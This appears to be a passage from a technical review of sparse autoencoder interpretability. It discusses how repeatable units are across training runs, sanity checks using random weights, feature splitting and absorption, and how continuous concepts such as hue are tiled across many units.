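The relaxed archetypal autoencoder was about as repeatable as the older method and reconstructed almost as much as ordinary Top-k. However, the constraint may not be the only reason for its repeatability. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix, so unit 1 begins at the first cluster centre, unit 2 at the second, and so on. If the runs share their cluster centres, they also start from the same dictionary, whereas ordinary autoencoders usually start from random decoder vectors. Starting an ordinary Top-k autoencoder from the same centres would show how much of the gain in repeatability comes from the constraint.

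Units can be repeatable and still wrong. A method that returned the same 2,000 cluster centres every time would score 1 for repeatability, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether units follow known objects. They made collages of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20 kinds, and passed them through an image model. They then trained an autoencoder with one unit per kind, and for each kind looked for the unit and threshold that best indicated whether that kind was present.

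With DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder, 81% for Top-k and 80% for L1. Answering "absent" every time would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds, so the units of the ordinary autoencoders corresponded only loosely to the objects. The archetypal autoencoder's higher accuracy suggests that its constraint, or the starting point that comes with it, improves more than repeatability.

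### A different meaning of "stability"

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, also report high stability, but they use the word for a property of a single dictionary. If each input uses at most K units and every two decoder vectors of length 1 overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1), two different sets of active units can't produce the same activation. For K = 10, the limit is 0.053. Their stability score measures how far up the distributions of overlap and of the number of active units this condition holds. They measure overlap with an inner product adapted to the model's activations.

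In their own autoencoder, a unit activates when its input passes either a positive or a negative threshold, both learned in training. On two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B, it scored about 98.5 out of 100, compared with 42 for Top-k on FLUX. It also reconstructed 96% of the variance on FLUX, compared with 88% for Top-k. They found similar results in language models.

A score of 98.5 does not mean that 98.5% of the units would recur. For example, turning a pair of perpendicular decoder vectors by 45 degrees in two dimensions leaves them just as distinguishable from each other, but the new pair has no vector in common with the old one. The identifiability theorems connect distinguishability to recurrence only under further conditions, such as sufficiently varied sparse data and accurate reconstruction.

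Hu and colleagues found that more distinguishable units tend to have clearer meanings. But for image models, Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the largest overlap in a dictionary and how well a language model could explain its units. Researchers would still need to measure how often units recur when these autoencoders are trained with different random seeds.

### What an autoencoder with random parts can do

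Another way to test whether units reflect learning is to limit what the autoencoder can learn and see whether its scores fall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with language models. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. A third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each decoder vector change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

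The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active units. The concept test measures how accurately the single best unit predicts a property of the text, such as its sentiment (guessing scores 0.50). The editing test measures whether changing units alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

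| Version | Variance reconstructed | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the units were used to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

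Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. Their description of the controls as matching the trained autoencoders is a little too strong. Across two language models, the trained versions reconstructed significantly more in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on the concept test and 20 of 30 on the editing test. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal, because each version had only three runs.

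Two of the three controls have a fully trained encoder, which is the part that determines when a unit is active. The good descriptions of their units show that a unit can be selective even if its decoder vector means little, but they don't show that selectivity arises without learning.

Vectors in the soft-frozen decoder can also move far enough to align partly with real features. If r is a vector's random starting direction and f is a real feature perpendicular to it, the vector 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the 0.8 limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random starting vector, but partial alignment may still be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine similarity of at most 0.31 with such a perpendicular feature, the concept score fell only from 0.66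 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This freedom therefore explains at most part of the performance.

The random encoder is the fairest control for selectivity, since training adjusts only its thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its units had description scores above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Training therefore made the typical unit much easier to describe, but some random units also had clear descriptions. This is plausible because the language model already places related texts near one another, and a high threshold on a random direction can pick out one such group. The concept test gives the random encoder another advantage by picking the best of 73,728 units, much as Le and colleagues picked the best face unit.

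An autoencoder can reconstruct much of its data while recovering very few of the features that generated it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). Ordinary Top-k recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, Top-k recovered 43% and three other types of autoencoder recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

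Korznikov and colleagues answer the objection that units may be meaningful only in groups by pointing out that researchers label and edit units one at a time. They also repeated the concept test with five units instead of one, and the best control still scored only 3% to 8% below the trained autoencoder. They present their results as a criticism of the tests and say an autoencoder that clearly beat the controls would provide stronger evidence of learned features.

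In their only test on an image model, they compared trained and untrained autoencoders on four layers of CLIP by visually inspecting images that activated rarely active units to different degrees. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' edited pictures, which did separate trained units from untrained ones, are better evidence for image models.

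### Random weights in the model under study

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained Top-k autoencoders on activations from Pythia models, some with learned weights and others with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the units were often about as accurate with random weights as with learned ones. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they replaced the input for each word with new noise every time the word occurred.

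The descriptions of units in the random models must therefore reflect structure in the text. Individual words are already sparse, recurring inputs, and a random network can pass this structure on. Units from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or parts of words). Units became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in the trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found only small similarities between autoencoders trained on a random and a trained version of Pythia 70M.

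The result does not hold for every model. Heap and colleagues note that description scores distinguished the trained one-layer language model of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues from a random one. They also note that autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

An image model with random weights would probably preserve some colours and edges in the same way, so a unit for red would be weak evidence of what a trained model had learned. CLIP's unit for both photographs and cartoons of crashes would be much harder to explain without training. Repeating the experiment on image models would test this.

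### When a general unit breaks up

Even when units reflect real structure, the number of units affects how finely they divide it. Suppose there are three equally common dog breeds, and an image model represents every dog as 2g + b, where g is a direction common to all dogs and b is a direction specific to the dog's breed. These four directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1.

If the autoencoder has only one unit for dogs, its best decoder vector points towards the average of the three breeds, and the squared error is 0.67 per image. If it has three, each breed can have its own unit and the error is zero, still with one active unit per image. This replacement of a general "dog" unit with narrower ones is called feature splitting. Each new unit is active only for dogs but misses two thirds of them, so its F1 score for "dog" is 0.5, while the single unit scored 1.

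Adding a fourth unit may not bring back the general "dog" unit. One "dog" unit and three units for what is specific to each breed could also reconstruct every image, but each image would activate two units, at 2 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 3. If a single unit represents each breed completely, each image activates only that unit, at √5, for an L1 penalty of about 2.24. Both L1 and a strict limit on the number of active units therefore favour splitting "dog" into breeds.

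Absorption leaves the general unit in place, but the unit stops activating on some examples of its concept. Suppose Dalmatians are the only breed common enough to have their own unit, and a "dog" unit with decoder vector g covers the other breeds. For a Dalmatian, whose breed direction is b₁, the autoencoder has two ways to produce 2g + b₁.

| | "Dog" unit | "Dalmatian" unit | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
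| Shared work | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Absorption | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

With absorption, the "Dalmatian" unit's decoder vector includes the general dog direction, so the "dog" unit can stay inactive on Dalmatians. A one-layer encoder can compute this if the "dog" unit has encoder weights g − 2b₁ and no bias, which give it an input of 2 for other dogs and 0 for Dalmatians. The images that activate the unit most would all show dogs, and raising its activation would still add the dog direction, so neither check would reveal that it never activates on Dalmatians.

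The earlier example of absorption, the unit that missed "elephant", came from language models. In image models, Klotz and colleagues found that groups of units match labels better than single units, which is consistent with both splitting and absorption but doesn't distinguish between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal mechanisms of AI models, lists both among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, alongside instability across seeds.

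Absorption and the differences in units between runs may have partly separate causes. Absorption becomes more common when fewer units are active and when training lasts longer, but Paulo and Belrose found that both changes made runs agree more. They infer that absorption is not the main reason units differ between runs.

### The shapes that different autoencoders can isolate

Unlike breeds, which are separate categories, brightness, hue and position have no natural boundaries. An autoencoder has to impose its own, and its activation rule limits where it can place them. Suppose an image model represents brightness along a straight line from dark to bright. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a threshold, so it can respond to bright images or to dark ones, but no single unit can respond only to medium ones.

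Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The Top-k rule keeps only the k most active units, which allows more flexible regions, but concepts still have to differ in direction. It also uses the same number of units for simple and complex concepts. In artificial data with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, Top-k reconstructed 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

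As an alternative, they designed SpaDE, which activates units according to how close the input is to each unit's stored point. The activations always add to 1, and those of distant units are exactly zero. For example, if three units have stored points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the scaling factor is 1, an input at 0.2 gives activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. An input at 1 activates only the middle unit, so this unit can represent "medium".

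Hindupur and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder, each with 200 units, on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. The best units in one type, SpaDE, matched the classes most closely, with perfect F1 scores for a few classes, including English springer spaniels and French horns. The ReLU units' scores varied widely between classes. These results support the view that the activation rule affects which concepts single units can isolate. However, SpaDE can make units too specialised, and the ten classes are mutually exclusive by design.

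### Why many units share one continuous concept

If a continuous concept follows a curve, even ReLU units can each isolate a section of it. Suppose an image model represents hue, which runs from red through green and blue back to red, as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four ReLU units with decoder vectors at right angles can reconstruct every hue exactly. The table shows the effect of spreading more units evenly around the circle. The middle columns assume exact reconstruction at the lowest L1 penalty, and the last column gives the squared error if only one unit may be active.

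| Units | Range of hues per unit | Average L1 penalty | Error with one active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 60° | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 20° | 1.00 | 0.003 |

Both L1 and a Top-k rule with k = 1 therefore favour more units with narrower ranges, although the benefit soon becomes small. With 36 units, one might respond only to orange, which would make it highly selective and easy to name, but no unit would represent hue as a whole. Each would cover a small part of the hue range, as a place field covers a small part of a room. Gorton's curve detectors for different orientations are a likely example from an image model.

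Editing a single unit can also give misleading results. In the 12-unit code, a hue at 0° activates one unit at strength 1. Switching on the neighbouring 30° unit at strength 1 as well produces a point at 15° that is 1.93 from the centre, well outside the circle. To change the hue properly, one unit has to become less active as the other becomes more active.

Bhalla and colleagues found such curves, which they call concept manifolds, in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, days of the week and years. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same activations. None of the types represented these concepts with a compact group of units, and reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added units well beyond the number of dimensions each curve needed. They call this dilution, because many overlapping units share the concept without dividing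 it cleanly. Among the units that responded to years, some responded to the last digit, so that one might be active for 1977, 1987 and 1997, while others indicated the decade.

In artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, a compact group of units represented each shape best when k was near 4, the number of shapes the data were designed to combine. With a smaller k, the shapes split across unrelated units, and with a larger k, many redundant units were active at once. More sparsity therefore doesn't always give a clearer code for a continuous concept.

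Tiling might also explain some of the differences between training runs, since Bhalla and colleagues note that different tilings can represent the same curve equally well. On the circle, turning all the decoder vectors by the same angle changes neither the average penalty nor the average error. But such a rotation alone could not produce the unmatched units that Paulo and Belrose counted. Even with four units and the worst possible shift, 45 degrees, each unit has a partner in the other run with a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above their threshold for a match. For tiling to explain the unmatched units, concepts would have to curve through more dimensions, or runs would have to assign different numbers of units to the same concept.

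To recover whole concepts, Bhalla and colleagues group units that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, after accounting for how often each is active on its own. They include the rare pairings because units that cover distant parts of the same curve are seldom active at the same time. In Llama, this method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, while the similarity of decoder vectors did not reveal them. They consider the method unreliable when units mix several concepts, because it is then unclear which units are active together.
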